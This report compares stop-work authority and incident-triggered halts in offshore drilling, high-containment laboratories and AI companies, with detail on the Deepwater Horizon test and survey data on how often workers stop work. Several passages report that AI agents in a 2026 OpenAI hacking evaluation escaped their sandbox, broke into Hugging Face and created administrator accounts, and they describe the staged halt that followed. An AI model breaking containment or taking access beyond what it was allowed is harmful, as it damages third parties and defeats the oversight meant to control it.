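# Stop-work authority and incident-triggered halts in offshore drilling, laboratories and AI companies

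## Who can halt hazardous work, and how far a halt reaches

Stop-work authority gives every worker on a site the power to halt a task they judge to be an imminent danger. Many construction and drilling employers adopt it voluntarily. The US offshore drilling regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), made it compulsory on oil and gas facilities at sea with the rule *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013).

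Hazardous work can also stop on orders from above. A manager or an inspector can close a site, the head of an organization can suspend its operations, and a government can stop work across a whole industry. These halts differ in who orders them, what triggers them, who bears the losses and, above all, how many people have to stop work.

### Four reaches

The smallest halt covers one task, as when a worker on a building site calls a stop because someone is standing under a load that a crane is moving. *Stop-work authority*, a Safety+Health magazine article on how companies run stop-work programs, describes the usual sequence: the crew stops, discusses the reason, notifies a supervisor, corrects the problem and resumes. The correction may take a minute if someone only has to move a tripping hazard.

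One person can call this kind of halt on their own judgment. US offshore rules require an imminent risk, which *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, the text of those rules on eCFR, defines as a condition that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives the order to stop must comply at once. Each offshore facility has a named person with ultimate work authority, meaning the final say over operations and safety at a given moment. That person, rather than the worker who called the halt, decides when work resumes and must put the decision in writing. The employer pays for the lost time, and its client may pay too. Michael Gentry, a safety executive at the drilling-services firm Cascade Environmental, told Safety+Health that clients who do not know the risks of drilling can become impatient with stoppages.

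A worker's legal right to refuse a dangerous task is narrower than the authority to halt work, because it applies only to that worker and leaves others free to do the task.

A manager or an official usually gives the order when a halt covers a whole unit or site rather than a single task. BSEE's *Incidents of Noncompliance (INCs)* lists the regulator's options when an offshore operator breaks its rules. BSEE can issue a warning, which doesn't stop any work. It can also order a component shut-in, which takes one piece of equipment out of use, or a facility shut-in, which closes the whole installation until the operator has corrected the violation. An inspector who finds an unsafe situation that threatens an entire platform would choose the facility shut-in. The operator then loses production and pays for the repairs, and BSEE may add a fine. The operator has 60 days to appeal.

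An organization's leaders normally order a halt that covers all of it, usually after an incident or a run of them. In a stand-down, for example, leaders suspend normal work for a time so that everyone can review safety. OpenAI took a related step in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists a delay to training runs for its most advanced models among the responses. A regulator can also halt one organization's work. According to BSEE's *Enforcement Tools*, companies with recurring violations may have their operations suspended or lose their status as operators. A halt that binds only the organization that had the incident is a single-operator halt, whoever orders it, and that organization bears most of the burden while its competitors keep working.

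An industry-wide halt binds every organization that does the same kind of work, and generally only a government can order one. After the explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, including by companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Governments order such halts because one company's accident may have exposed a weakness that others share. The halt protects workers at companies that do share the weakness, but companies that don't, and their suppliers, lose money because of another company's mistake.

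Some shutdowns are automatic. An offshore well has a blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on the seabed. Its "deadman" circuit closes the well if the power, communication and hydraulic lines from the rig all fail, but a driller can also close the well by pressing a button. This section is about shutdowns that people trigger, which depend on someone noticing the danger and being willing to act.

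### Before harm and after an incident

Workers use stop-work authority before anyone gets hurt, so they must act on a suspicion without knowing whether an accident would follow, and often nobody ever finds out. If a crew stops to straighten a sling and then lifts the load without trouble, they cannot tell whether the sling would have held anyway.

Leaders order stand-downs and moratoria after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. (A moratorium bans a class of activity, in one organization or a whole industry, for a set period or until a review is complete.) Having an actual event to point to makes the order much easier to justify, but leaders may not know whether the cause of that event is also present in places where nothing has happened yet. Leaders of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had to judge this in 2014 after lapses with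 anthrax and influenza in the agency's own laboratories.

The two kinds of halt also end differently. Offshore, a stopped task can restart as soon as the holder of ultimate work authority determines that the imminent risk does not exist or has passed. Work halted after an incident tends to stay stopped until an investigation has found enough, and people can disagree for a long time about whether it has. Regulators' shut-ins don't fully match either kind, because an inspector orders one over a violation, whether or not it is about to hurt someone, and lifts the order once the operator has fixed the violation.

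### Three workplaces

*Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, 2012) describes how several companies divide the work on an offshore rig. The operator plans the well and holds overall responsibility for decisions about it. It hires a drilling contractor, which supplies the rig and most of the crew, and service companies that pump cement, manage drilling fluid or monitor the well. At Macondo, the well that the Deepwater Horizon was drilling, BP was the operator, Transocean the drilling contractor and Halliburton the cementing company. BP's representatives on board were the well site leaders, each known in the trade as "the company man". Transocean's offshore installation manager ran the contractor's crew, and under him toolpushers coordinated the drillers' work.

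According to the *Chief Counsel's Report* of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, seven of the 126 people on the rig on the day of the accident worked for BP, the company in charge of the well. The report lists a contract rate of $533,495 a day for the rig and a total daily cost to BP of about $1 million, including fuel, supplies and services. The contract excused BP from paying for rig time lost to certain equipment repairs beyond 24 hours in a month.

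A rig can remain dangerous after drilling stops, because the oil and gas below are still under great pressure. The crew holds them back with a column of heavy fluid called mud. If oil or gas starts to flow into the well (a "kick"), the crew has to respond quickly, because it has fewer options as the flow rises towards the surface. The blowout preventer's valves take 40 seconds to a minute to close. These dangers are presumably one reason the offshore rules make the person in charge of a job responsible for stopping it in an orderly and safe way.

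Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have a formal ladder of precautions. The CDC and the National Institutes of Health publish the manual that defines it, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, and ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US government's health preparedness agency, summarizes the four steps:

- Level 1 is for agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults.
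- Level 2 is for moderate-risk agents, which can harm a worker who inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin.
- Level 3 is for agents that can travel through the air and kill a person who breathes them in. Researchers do every experiment inside a safety cabinet or a sealed enclosure, and the ventilation draws air from the corridor into the laboratory so that it does not drift out.
- Level 4 is for agents that pose a high risk of airborne infection and cause life-threatening disease for which no vaccine or therapy exists. Staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply, or work only through sealed cabinets, in an isolated zone or a separate building.

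The hazard in a high-containment laboratory (biosafety level 3 or 4) is harder to notice than a swinging load. A technician may breathe in a microbe without realizing it, and learn of it days later or never. Here too the hazard outlasts the halt, because the cultures and samples stay in the building and still need containment after the experiments stop.

At an AI company, the third workplace, the hazardous work consists of computing jobs. The company trains AI models in training runs, which last days to months, and tests what they can or will do in evaluation runs. Many current models work as agents, meaning they can take actions on a computer, such as running programs, as well as produce text. OpenAI describes how it tries to contain those actions in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's code can affect. When OpenAI tests hacking ability, it has a capable model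 attack software without some of the safeguards used in its public products, so that it can measure everything the model can do.

Nobody stands beside such a job as it runs. Monitoring software alerts an on-call responder, an employee whose turn it is to deal with alerts, who must decide what to do. The responder is in no physical danger and sees the hazard only as entries in a log. Responders may also have work to do after stopping the job. In July 2026, they had to remove 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's models had created, according to the company's technical report on the incident.

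OpenAI also widened that response in steps. It first stopped the runs of one evaluation, then shut down all jobs that used one family of experimental models, and on July 25 ended all training and use of the model at the center of the incident. A halt can widen from one reach to the next as people learn more, so the four reaches are often stages of a single response.

### Two errors, and who bears them

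Anyone who can halt work can err by stopping safe work or by letting dangerous work continue. A false stop is a halt after which nobody finds a hazard, and it was not necessarily a bad decision given what the person knew at the time.

A halt is worthwhile, for everyone taken together, when it costs less than the loss from an accident multiplied by the probability that the halt prevents one. At $1 million a day, an hour's pause on the Deepwater Horizon cost about $42,000. If a blowout would do $1 billion of damage (an illustrative figure), an hour's halt would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 1 in 24,000 chance of preventing the blowout. With figures like these, a crew ought to tolerate a great many false stops.

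A halt may be worthwhile for everyone taken together and still hurt individuals on the rig. The harm comes the same day and falls on people who can be named: the operator paying for the rig, the supervisor whose schedule slips, and the worker who spoke up and turned out to be mistaken. Carrying on usually harms no one, because most risky work ends without an accident. When an accident does happen, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the schedule. On a rig, these are mostly contractors' employees. A laboratory infection may spread from the worker to the public, and an AI system that escapes its sandbox may damage a company that did not know a test was under way.

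Employers bear part of the cost of an injury. Bill Petersen, director of safety at Brieser Construction, told Safety+Health that his company would rather lose time and money than face an injury and the compensation claims and lawsuits that follow. This explains why a firm might sincerely want its workers to stop more often. The risk of a lawsuit is a weaker incentive for a supervisor, who knows that stopping will cause a delay but can only guess whether continuing would lead to a lawsuit.

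OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows how hard the second error can be to recognize, even afterwards. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the company's research network. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. About two weeks later, agents in evaluations of the same kind broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the June alert among those signs, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. But the company had rebuilt the affected system by then, and the agents got out through a different flaw. A halt on June 27 might have led someone to look harder at what the agents were doing, or it might have ended after a day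 or two without preventing the break-in.

Halting work mistakenly and halting it too late both do more harm when the halt is wider. Mistakenly stopping one task wastes part of a shift, while a mistaken moratorium can idle companies that were working safely. If a government waits too long to impose a moratorium, every site with the same weakness remains at risk. This is a reason to give the power to stop work to the person nearest the hazard, who can use it early and with little disruption. Whether that works depends on whether having the power changes what people do, which a rule alone cannot settle.

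## Stop-work authority offshore, before and after Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, staff of the three main companies on the Deepwater Horizon already had permission to stop any job they thought unsafe, but none of them used it. That evening the Macondo well blew out, killing eleven men, and almost five million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico over the next 87 days. The US government responded to the accident with rules that made stop-work authority compulsory offshore.

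### The policies already in force

The main federal investigation, *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), describes each company's safety programs. It was published by the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), then the offshore regulator and a predecessor of BSEE. Transocean told all employees that they had an obligation "to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident from occurring". It had a procedure called "time out for safety" and four other programs, THINK, START, CAKES and FOCUS, for planning tasks and spotting hazards. Kent Wells of BP testified that the company wanted every employee to know that they could stop the job at any point over an unaddressed hazard. Halliburton gave its staff cards for reporting hazards.

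Every witness who testified to the investigators knew about stop-work authority, so ignorance of the policy can't explain why nobody used it.

A month before the blowout, the auditing firm Lloyd's Register examined safety among Transocean's crews, including the one on the Deepwater Horizon. Its auditors found a strong team culture on the rig and a high level of trust between crews. Most of the crew felt comfortable identifying the hazards of their own jobs, but supervisors and rig leaders worried that workers missed some, especially hazards that emerged or grew during a task. "They don't know what they don't know," the auditors wrote. In an email to BP that month, a Transocean rig manager wrote that crew members "are only following your lead" until they get used to identifying hazards for themselves.

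Crew members can trust one another and still fear what may happen if they stop a job, particularly one that belongs to the client. Pressure to control costs also discouraged stopping work. Transocean based 60% of a rig worker's bonus on cost-related measures and 20% on safety. At BP, 12 of the 13 performance evaluations BOEMRE reviewed for people involved in Macondo included cost savings as a specific measure. On the day of the blowout, a BP contractor suggested an extra run to wash part of the well. John Guide, BP's wells team leader, replied that nobody would ever know whether the contractor's "million dollar flush run" had been necessary, and asked how it helped BP towards "sector leadership".

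### What the crew was testing

By April 20 the crew had finished drilling. BP meant to seal the well, send the rig to another job and have a different rig prepare the well for production later. Halliburton had just pumped cement to seal the bottom of the well. Until then, a column of heavy mud reaching up to the rig had held the oil and gas down. Before leaving, the crew would replace the upper part of that column with seawater, which is much lighter, so the cement would have to hold back the oil and gas.

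A negative pressure test imitates those conditions while the crew can still go back. They pump seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud out of the top part of the well (at Macondo, down to 8,367 feet below sea level). Then they close the annular preventer, a rubber ring in the blowout preventer that seals the gap around the drill pipe, so that the mud in the riser, the wide pipe between the seabed and the rig, no longer presses on the well below. Finally, they open a valve at the top of the drill pipe, let the pressure fall to zero, shut the valve and watch. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows, but a rise in pressure means something is leaking in from the rock outside.

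The well had passed two other pressure tests earlier that day, but only the negative test could check the cement at the bottom, as the Chief Counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling explains.

BP had made the test harder to interpret through its choice of spacer, the buffer fluid that separates the mud from the seawater. It used 454 barrels of spacer, more than twice the usual amount, and made it from thick material left over from a batch prepared to plug leaks in the well. BP reasoned that once the material had passed through the well as spacer, the company could dump it overboard instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. As far as the Chief Counsel's team could discover, no company had used or even tested such a spacer before. It was nearly twice as dense as seawater, so it was liable to sink back through the seawater, and the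 mud supplier had warned BP that it could congeal in narrow passages.

Nobody on the rig seems to have worked out beforehand what pressures, or how much returning fluid, to expect from a sound well.

### Three hours of bad readings

The table follows the National Commission's reconstruction, with pressures in pounds per square inch (psi). The kill line is a separate high-pressure pipe between the rig and the blowout preventer. During the test, the kill line and the drill pipe were both open to the same well, so their pressures should have matched.

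| Time | What the instruments or the crew showed | What the crew did next |
|---|---|---|
| 4:53 p.m. | Drill pipe at 2,325 psi, about 700 too high | Carried on |
| 4:55 p.m. | Drill pipe and kill line, both at 1,250 psi, moved apart to 1,400 and 645 when the crew connected them | Carried on |
| 4:58 p.m. | Drill pipe would not drop below 260 psi, then rose to 1,262 | Closed the drill pipe and looked for a cause |
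| 5:10 p.m. | Fluid level in the riser was falling | Tightened the annular preventer and refilled the riser |
| 5:26 p.m. | Drill pipe reached zero but gave back 15 barrels of fluid, where three to five would be normal, then rose to 773 psi | Released the pressure again, this time through the kill line |
| 5:53 p.m. | Drill pipe fell almost to zero, then climbed to 1,400 psi over 30 to 40 minutes | Discussed the result and ran a second test |
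| About 7:45 p.m. | Kill line at zero for 30 minutes, drill pipe still at 1,400 psi | Declared the test a success |

Several people noticed that something was wrong. Shortly after 5 p.m. the drill shack, the cabin from which the driller works, was crowded. The night crew was arriving for the 6 p.m. shift change, and a party of BP and Transocean executives was touring the rig. One of the visitors, Daun Winslow of Transocean, saw that the drilling team was confused and asked Transocean's offshore installation manager, Jimmy Harrell, and senior toolpusher, Randy Ezell, to stay behind and help. Harrell had the crew tighten the annular preventer, and the level in the riser held steady.

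Harrell's repair was sensible, and the leak he fixed could have explained every odd reading until then. But some of the heavy spacer had probably leaked into the well by that time, and nobody cleared it out. When the pressure rose again at 5:26 with the preventer sealed, the leak could no longer explain it. In the Chief Counsel's view, only failed cement could explain what the crew was now seeing.

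Bob Kaluza, BP's day-shift well site leader, seems to have been unsure. He had four years of deepwater experience but none on this rig. He was filling in for a colleague away on a course, and BOEMRE found that nobody had briefed him in detail on the well's earlier problems. Shortly before 6 p.m., he reportedly said, "Let's open the kill line and see what happens." He then went to talk to Don Vidrine, the BP well site leader about to relieve him.

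Both men treated the rise to 1,400 psi as a concern. They discussed it in the drill shack with the driller, the assistant driller, Transocean's night toolpusher Jason Anderson and BP trainee Lee Lambert. Experienced members of the Transocean crew attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud in the riser pressed on the rubber preventer, which passed the pressure on to the fluid below. The well site leaders accepted this theory, which the Chief Counsel calls "facially implausible".

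They then ran the second test on the kill line, at least partly because BP had told the regulator in a permit application that it would test there. Pressure on the kill line stayed at zero, but nobody explained why the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. BOEMRE's engineers thought the thick spacer would have resisted flowing in the cold kill line and so kept its pressure readings low. If so, the zero reading was falsely reassuring.

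After the test was declared a success, the crew went on to replace the mud in the riser with seawater. Pressure anomalies appeared between 9:01 and 9:14 p.m. and again between 9:27 and 9:40. The crew did not realize that the well was flowing until 9:42, about eight minutes before the blowout. By the time they activated the blowout preventer, oil and gas had passed it.

### Where someone could have stopped

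The cheapest chance to stop came at 4:55, when the pressures in the two pipes differed. The crew could have opened the preventer, pumped in more seawater to push out the rest of the spacer, and started again. The first round of pumping had taken about an hour, so a repeat would have cost BP roughly $40,000 in rig time. After 5:26 there was a stronger case for stopping altogether. The longest opportunity came during the discussion between about 6:30 and 7:45, when both well site leaders knew about the 1,400 psi reading and the rig was in no immediate danger. Vidrine also noted the anomalies, and BOEMRE lists the failure of Mark Hafle, a BP engineer on shore, to investigate or resolve them as a possible contributing cause.

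It is hard to say how far anyone in the drill shack held back doubts. Many of the men involved died in the explosion. Kaluza and Vidrine survived but declined to speak to the Chief Counsel's team, which had to rely on BP's notes of earlier interviews, pressure records and other people's testimony. There is some evidence that one of them sincerely believed the wrong explanation. Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* mentions that less than a week after the blowout, one of the two well site leaders was still telling senior engineers "I believe there is a bladder effect". He had an obvious motive to defend his decision, but if he meant it, he had stopped thinking the well was leaking and was not suppressing a fear that it was.

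BOEMRE's investigators found no evidence that the crew was aware of the many anomalies on April 19 and 20, yet they named the crew's failure to stop work after "multiple hazards and warnings" as a contributing cause. These findings are consistent only if the crew saw the readings without understanding them as warnings. That explanation seems too generous to the crew in the case of the 1,400 psi reading, since people worried about it for about an hour, according to the Chief Counsel's account.

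### What the 2013 rule requires

On September 14, 2011, the date of its Macondo report, BOEMRE proposed making stop-work authority compulsory. An October 2010 rule already required offshore operators to run a safety and environmental management system (SEMS), a documented program for finding and controlling hazards, and the proposal would add stop-work authority to that program. BSEE published the final rule in the Federal Register (2013) on April 5, 2013, and gave operators until June 4, 2014 to comply with most of it.

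30 CFR 250.1930, the stop-work section, requires that "all personnel", including contractors' workers, be free to halt work or decline their own part in it "without fear of reprisal" when there is an imminent risk or danger. It makes stopping a responsibility as well as a permission, much as Transocean's policy had. A threat of significant environmental harm is enough to justify stopping, even if no person would be hurt.

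The same section requires immediate compliance and allows only the holder of ultimate work authority to restart the job. Operators must also teach the procedure to all new personnel at orientation, review it at every meeting that focuses on safety, and include it in each job safety analysis, the sheet on which a crew lists a task's steps and hazards before starting. They must keep records of the training and reviews for two years. The records must stay on the facility for 30 days, or until a mobile rig leaves if that is sooner.

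This section of the regulations requires an operator's procedures to let people stop work "without fear of reprisal". It sets no penalty for a supervisor who punishes someone for stopping a job, and it gives that person no way to claim back pay or get the job back. BSEE can cite or fine an operator whose program falls short, which puts some pressure on the company but does little for a worker it has dismissed. Other laws, covered in a later section of this report, may help that worker.

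Three neighboring sections deal with powers that are easy to confuse with this one.

**Ultimate work authority (250.1931)** belongs to one person at a time, and everyone on board must know who holds it, including when it passes to someone else. If several facilities are working together, one person must have authority over the whole operation. In an emergency that creates an imminent danger, that person may take whatever action they judge most effective. A deckhand can stop a job under 250.1930 but cannot restart it or take command of the emergency.

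**The employee participation plan (250.1932)** involves workers in designing the safety program but does not provide for stopping work. Managers must consult employees about the program and set out in writing how onshore and offshore employees will take part. Employees must also have access to the sections of the program relevant to their jobs.

Workers can **report unsafe conditions (250.1933)** to the regulator, BSEE. Operators must have a reporting procedure and post a notice about it where personnel will see it. A worker need only believe that a violation may have happened, and doesn't have to know which regulation was broken. BSEE can then investigate, but the job continues unless someone with the authority to stop it does so.

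### What the industry objected to

BSEE received 35 sets of comments on the proposal, from oil and gas companies, trade associations, environmental organizations and individuals. BSEE's summary of them in the Federal Register mentions no union and rarely identifies who made which point, so it is a poor guide to what rig workers thought of the proposal.

Some commenters argued that stop-work programs should stay voluntary. They said such programs had failed in past offshore accidents because workers hesitated to use them for fear of reprisal. BSEE replied that a mandatory program was necessary to promote safety and to make sure everyone knew their responsibility. A mandate does extend the policy to companies that had none, and it gives workers a federal rule to cite. But the commenters were describing workers who knew they could stop work and were afraid to. BSEE did not explain how compulsory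 training would reduce that fear, though keeping the programs voluntary would not have removed it either.

Several commenters wanted stop-work authority to apply only when a risk was "imminent and significant." They argued that most offshore work is dangerous to some degree, that crews manage this danger with barriers and controls, and that the authority should therefore cover only dangers outside the ordinary. BSEE agreed that most offshore operations carry some danger but declined the change because "significant" is difficult to quantify. It left operators to decide which activities and risks their programs needed to address.

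One commenter thought the supervisor of a task was often better placed to decide on a restart than the holder of ultimate work authority. BSEE disagreed because the holder is responsible for safety on the whole facility. The supervisor presumably knows the task better, but also has the most to lose if the job runs late. That conflict of interest seems to me a good reason for BSEE's choice, though BSEE did not give it.

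BSEE made smaller concessions, limiting the review of stop-work procedures to meetings mainly about safety and dropping a requirement to give every worker a card with its hotline number. Another commenter went further and proposed that operators commission an independent, anonymous survey of their safety culture at least every three years, partly to find out whether stop-work authority had become established in practice. BSEE saw value in the proposal and said it might consider it for future guidance or rules. The current sections on stop-work authority and employee participation do not require such a survey.

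### Whether the rule has changed since

The wording of sections 250.1930 to 250.1933 has not changed since 2013. The eCFR text current to August 14, 2026 lists only their original citation, from April 2013. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) changed other sections of the same subpart in June 2026, updating the industry standards that the regulations incorporate.

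A larger revision may follow. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025), published that July, lists a planned proposal called SEMS III. It would adopt the 2019 edition of the industry's recommended practice for offshore safety management, address the cybersecurity of control systems and update the audit requirements. The entry does not mention stop-work authority. The same agenda includes a proposal to put expiry dates in all future regulations issued under the main offshore drilling statute. If adopted, it could cause new provisions in SEMS III to lapse unless the Interior Department extends them.

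### Was the test result an "imminent risk"?

The 2013 rule applies to a condition, activity or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. With hindsight, the situation on the Deepwater Horizon on April 20, 2010 would plainly have met that test. One expert called the 1,400 psi reading a "conclusive failure", and later analysis showed that it was about what the crew would have seen with no cement in the well.

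It is less obvious from inside the drill shack, for two reasons. The first is the word "imminent". During the test the annular preventer was shut and mud still filled the riser, so the crew was fairly safe as long as it left things as they were. The deadly step came next, when they would open the preventer and remove the mud. That step was an "activity", and I think a fair reading of the rule would let someone stop it before it began. But a worker would have had to look at a gauge on a quiet rig and foresee an explosion a few hours later.

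The other difficulty is what "reasonably" means for a person who has just heard a reassuring explanation from more experienced colleagues. If Lambert, a trainee, doubted the bladder effect, was it reasonable for him to expect a blowout, or to expect that the senior men were right? Section 250.1930 does not specify that an unexplained result is enough to justify stopping work. BSEE left operators free to add that to their own procedures but did not require it.

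The situation was better suited to a hold point, a rule that nobody removes the mud until the test has passed and someone has accounted for every reading. A hold point makes the crew justify continuing, instead of making a worker justify stopping, as stop-work authority does. The test at Macondo was supposed to be a hold point, but it failed in that role because the people running it explained away a bad result.

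### What a written right could have changed that night

A federal rule might have made it a little easier for a contractor's employee to halt BP's operation, since BP would have had to comply at once and could not have treated the stop as a matter of Transocean's or Halliburton's internal policy. I doubt this would have mattered much, because the existing policies were already broad, people knew about them, and the crew would have learned about the federal rule through the same kind of orientation and safety meeting.

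The restart provision could have helped more. If anyone had called a stop at 6:30, the holder of ultimate work authority would have had to determine that there was no imminent risk before work resumed, and someone would have had to record that decision soon afterwards. It is harder to explain in writing why one pipe showed 1,400 psi and the other zero than to agree on an explanation in a crowded cabin. A stop would also have brought the question to someone responsible for the whole rig. BOEMRE found that the well site leaders had failed to discuss problems with the well with the managers on board. But the holder of ultimate work authority might also have accepted the bladder effect as an explanation, and the provision applies only after someone calls a stop.

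Ultimate work authority covers decisions on the facility, so making it clearer would not have settled the confusion on shore. Three days before the blowout, Guide, who worked in an office on shore, complained to a BP colleague that constant last-minute changes had the well site leaders "flying by the seat of our pants", and asked, "What is my authority?" BP had changed its procedure for leaving the well at least four times in nine days without a formal risk assessment.

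Stop-work authority could not have given the crew the knowledge to recognize a failed test. In an interim report on the accident, the National Academies saw "an insufficient consideration of risk" in the repeated decisions to proceed, and questioned whether key personnel knew enough about the operation. The missing calculations were simple, according to the National Commission's Chief Counsel. With them, the crew would have known to expect three to five barrels of fluid at 5:26, when 15 came back. If those figures had been on a sheet in the drill shack, a trainee or a mud engineer would have had firmer grounds than unease for stopping the job.

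## How often workers use the power to stop

Nobody used stop-work authority on the Deepwater Horizon on the day of the blowout, but a single case doesn't show how often workers usually use it. There is little research on the question. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) write in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* that safety experts of almost every school value stopping unsafe work, yet few have studied what it is like for workers to do it. Most of the available figures come from surveys, several of which measured something other than how often workers stop work.

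### Three different numbers

Any of three numbers could answer the question of how often workers stop unsafe jobs. Willingness is the share of workers who say they would stop an unsafe job, and experience is the share who say they have stopped one. The stopping rate is the number of stops divided by the number of occasions that called for one. Only the stopping rate measures how reliably workers use the authority when they need it, but it is by far the hardest to determine.

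Workers can easily say in a questionnaire that they would stop a job, because their answer doesn't delay any work. Asking whether they have stopped one in the past year doesn't measure how often they do so, because a single stop is enough for a yes. Suppose a worker notices three hazards a week, or about 150 a year, and stops work over one of them. She can truthfully answer yes, although she stopped work for fewer than 1% of the hazards she noticed. A company could therefore find that all its workers have stopped a job, even if they let nearly all the hazards pass.

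Calculating a stopping rate requires counting both the stops and the occasions when work should have stopped but didn't. The hypothetical figures below, for two rigs over one year, show how much the rate depends on the second count.

| | Rig A | Rig B |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in the company's log | 40 | 4 |
| Stops where there was a real hazard | 30 | 4 |
| Hazards that workers noticed | 75 | 5 |
| All hazards that called for a stop | 300 | 5 |
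| Stopping rate, noticed hazards only | 40% | 80% |
| Stopping rate, all hazards | 10% | 80% |

Rig A logs ten times as many stops as Rig B, but its crew lets 270 hazards pass, while Rig B's crew lets one pass. Neither manager would know how many hazards their crew let pass. They could count the stops in the log, and investigating each one may identify Rig A's ten false stops. But workers who noticed a hazard and carried on have little reason to report it, and they can't report hazards they didn't notice. Workers quoted in BehaviorLab's *Always Safe Q3 Observation of Hazards* (2022) describe how easily hazards go unnoticed. One explains that a newcomer to an installation finds it hard to tell whether a noise or vibration is abnormal.

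Accident reports reveal some of the occasions when workers could have stopped work but didn't. Incident reports often mention a bystander who saw that something was wrong and said nothing, according to EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011). But accident reports leave out the stops that prevented accidents, so they understate how often stop-work authority works.

### A survey that asked about occasions

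In 2010 the RAD Group, a Texas firm that sells safety training and consulting, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, online and in ten languages. Two-thirds worked in oil and gas services, and they ranged from roustabouts, who do general labor on a rig, to chief operating officers. By their own estimates, respondents saw an average of three unsafe acts a week and stepped in on 1.2 of them, or 39%, according to *Study* (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, 2011), an article in the trade magazine Drilling Contractor.

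Many companies ask workers to record unsafe acts on observation cards. Respondents estimated that they stepped in for 62% of the unsafe acts they both saw and recorded. Filling in cards may prompt people to act, or people may be more likely to fill in a card after they have spoken up. Either way, the rate for unrecorded acts must be lower than the overall rate of 39%. If workers recorded half of the acts they saw, the rate for unrecorded acts would be 16%.

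Respondents said that 79% of interventions changed the other person's behavior immediately and 48% changed it for good. Ragain and colleagues calculate that workers immediately stopped about a third of the unsafe acts they saw.

An intervention in this survey could be much smaller than a halt to work, and reminding a colleague to put on gloves would presumably count. So 39% may be far above the rate at which workers halt a whole task, particularly one that a client is paying for by the day. But a reminder may be enough when someone is working without gloves, and in that case the rate of stopping work shouldn't include the act.

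The survey answers also depend on memory. NOPSEMA's *Human Factors* (2020), an information paper from Australia's offshore safety regulator, warns that people like to think of themselves as good employees and may forget a hazard they didn't report or a colleague they didn't challenge. If RAD's average respondent actually saw six unsafe acts a week and forgot three that he let pass, his rate of stepping in was 20%. Such forgetting would make the reported rate too high, but RAD has a commercial interest in a low rate, which helps to sell the training in how to intervene that its consultants recommend in EHS Today.

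In the same survey, 97% of respondents said their company had a policy allowing them to stop unsafe work. Such a policy clearly doesn't make people step in every time. But the survey can't show whether these policies help, because almost all respondents had one. Without a policy, the same workers might have stepped in at a rate far below 39%.

Safety+Health, the National Safety Council's magazine, appears to have misreported RAD's result when it said that more than 60% of respondents "would not speak up or intervene" if they saw something unsafe. If workers step in on 39% of unsafe acts, it doesn't follow that 61% of workers are unwilling to speak up. Nearly everyone may step in sometimes, or a minority may always step in while the rest never do. The average is consistent with both possibilities, which call for different remedies. Safety+Health's *‘Safety voice’* is similarly ambiguous. In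 it, a researcher says several studies have found that more than half of employees don't voice a concern when they see something.

The magazine also refers to a survey, apparently the same one, in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work. RAD's published figures don't show this. Respondents' two main reasons for staying silent were that the other person would become angry or defensive (about 25%) and that speaking up would make no difference (about 20%). According to EHS Today, they did not say that supervisors discouraged them from stopping work. But Michael Allen of RAD told Safety+Health that workers feared retribution, so the firm may have had other grounds for the claim.

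### What offshore workforce surveys measure

Fear of speaking up does appear in a more recent survey of Australian offshore workers. Australian Unions' *Beneath the surface* presents 501 complete responses from January and February 2025. Three unions sent the questionnaire to their offshore members, who chose whether to answer. A quarter of respondents agreed that management pressures workers not to raise health and safety issues, compared with 16% in a 2023 survey of 3,043 workers across the Australian economy. The offshore figure is nine percentage points higher, or more than 50% higher in relative terms, though the unions describe it as "approximately 19% higher".

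The comparison is shaky because the unions recruited the two groups differently. For the 2023 survey, they used an outside panel with quotas for age, gender and state. Members with a grievance may have been more willing to complete the offshore questionnaire. Only 38 of the 501 offshore respondents gave drilling as their type of facility, while 180 worked on support vessels.

The unions also asked offshore workers who had needed time off after an injury or illness, but hadn't taken it, to give their reasons, and 72% chose worry about their job. The unions' summary says that 72% of offshore respondents worried that raising safety issues could harm their job security, although the question was about time off. The chart gives the number of respondents as 210, which is how many had been injured or ill. Only 18% of those went without time off that they needed, so the 72% is probably a share of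 fewer than 40 people.

The Australian Unions survey gives reason to suspect that some offshore workers keep quiet about problems. But Australian Unions report no question about stopping a job, and the survey doesn't measure whether workers would stop one, whether they have done so, or how often. A worker might stop a lift that is about to go wrong despite feeling pressure not to raise issues, or let it continue even without that pressure.

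Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, surveys workers every two years. In the thirteenth survey, in 2025, workers' ratings of the safety climate and working environment were stable, and most of the changes were improvements. More than 40% of employees, offshore and onshore, believed that inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe. Stable ratings do not show whether workers are stopping jobs more or less often than before.

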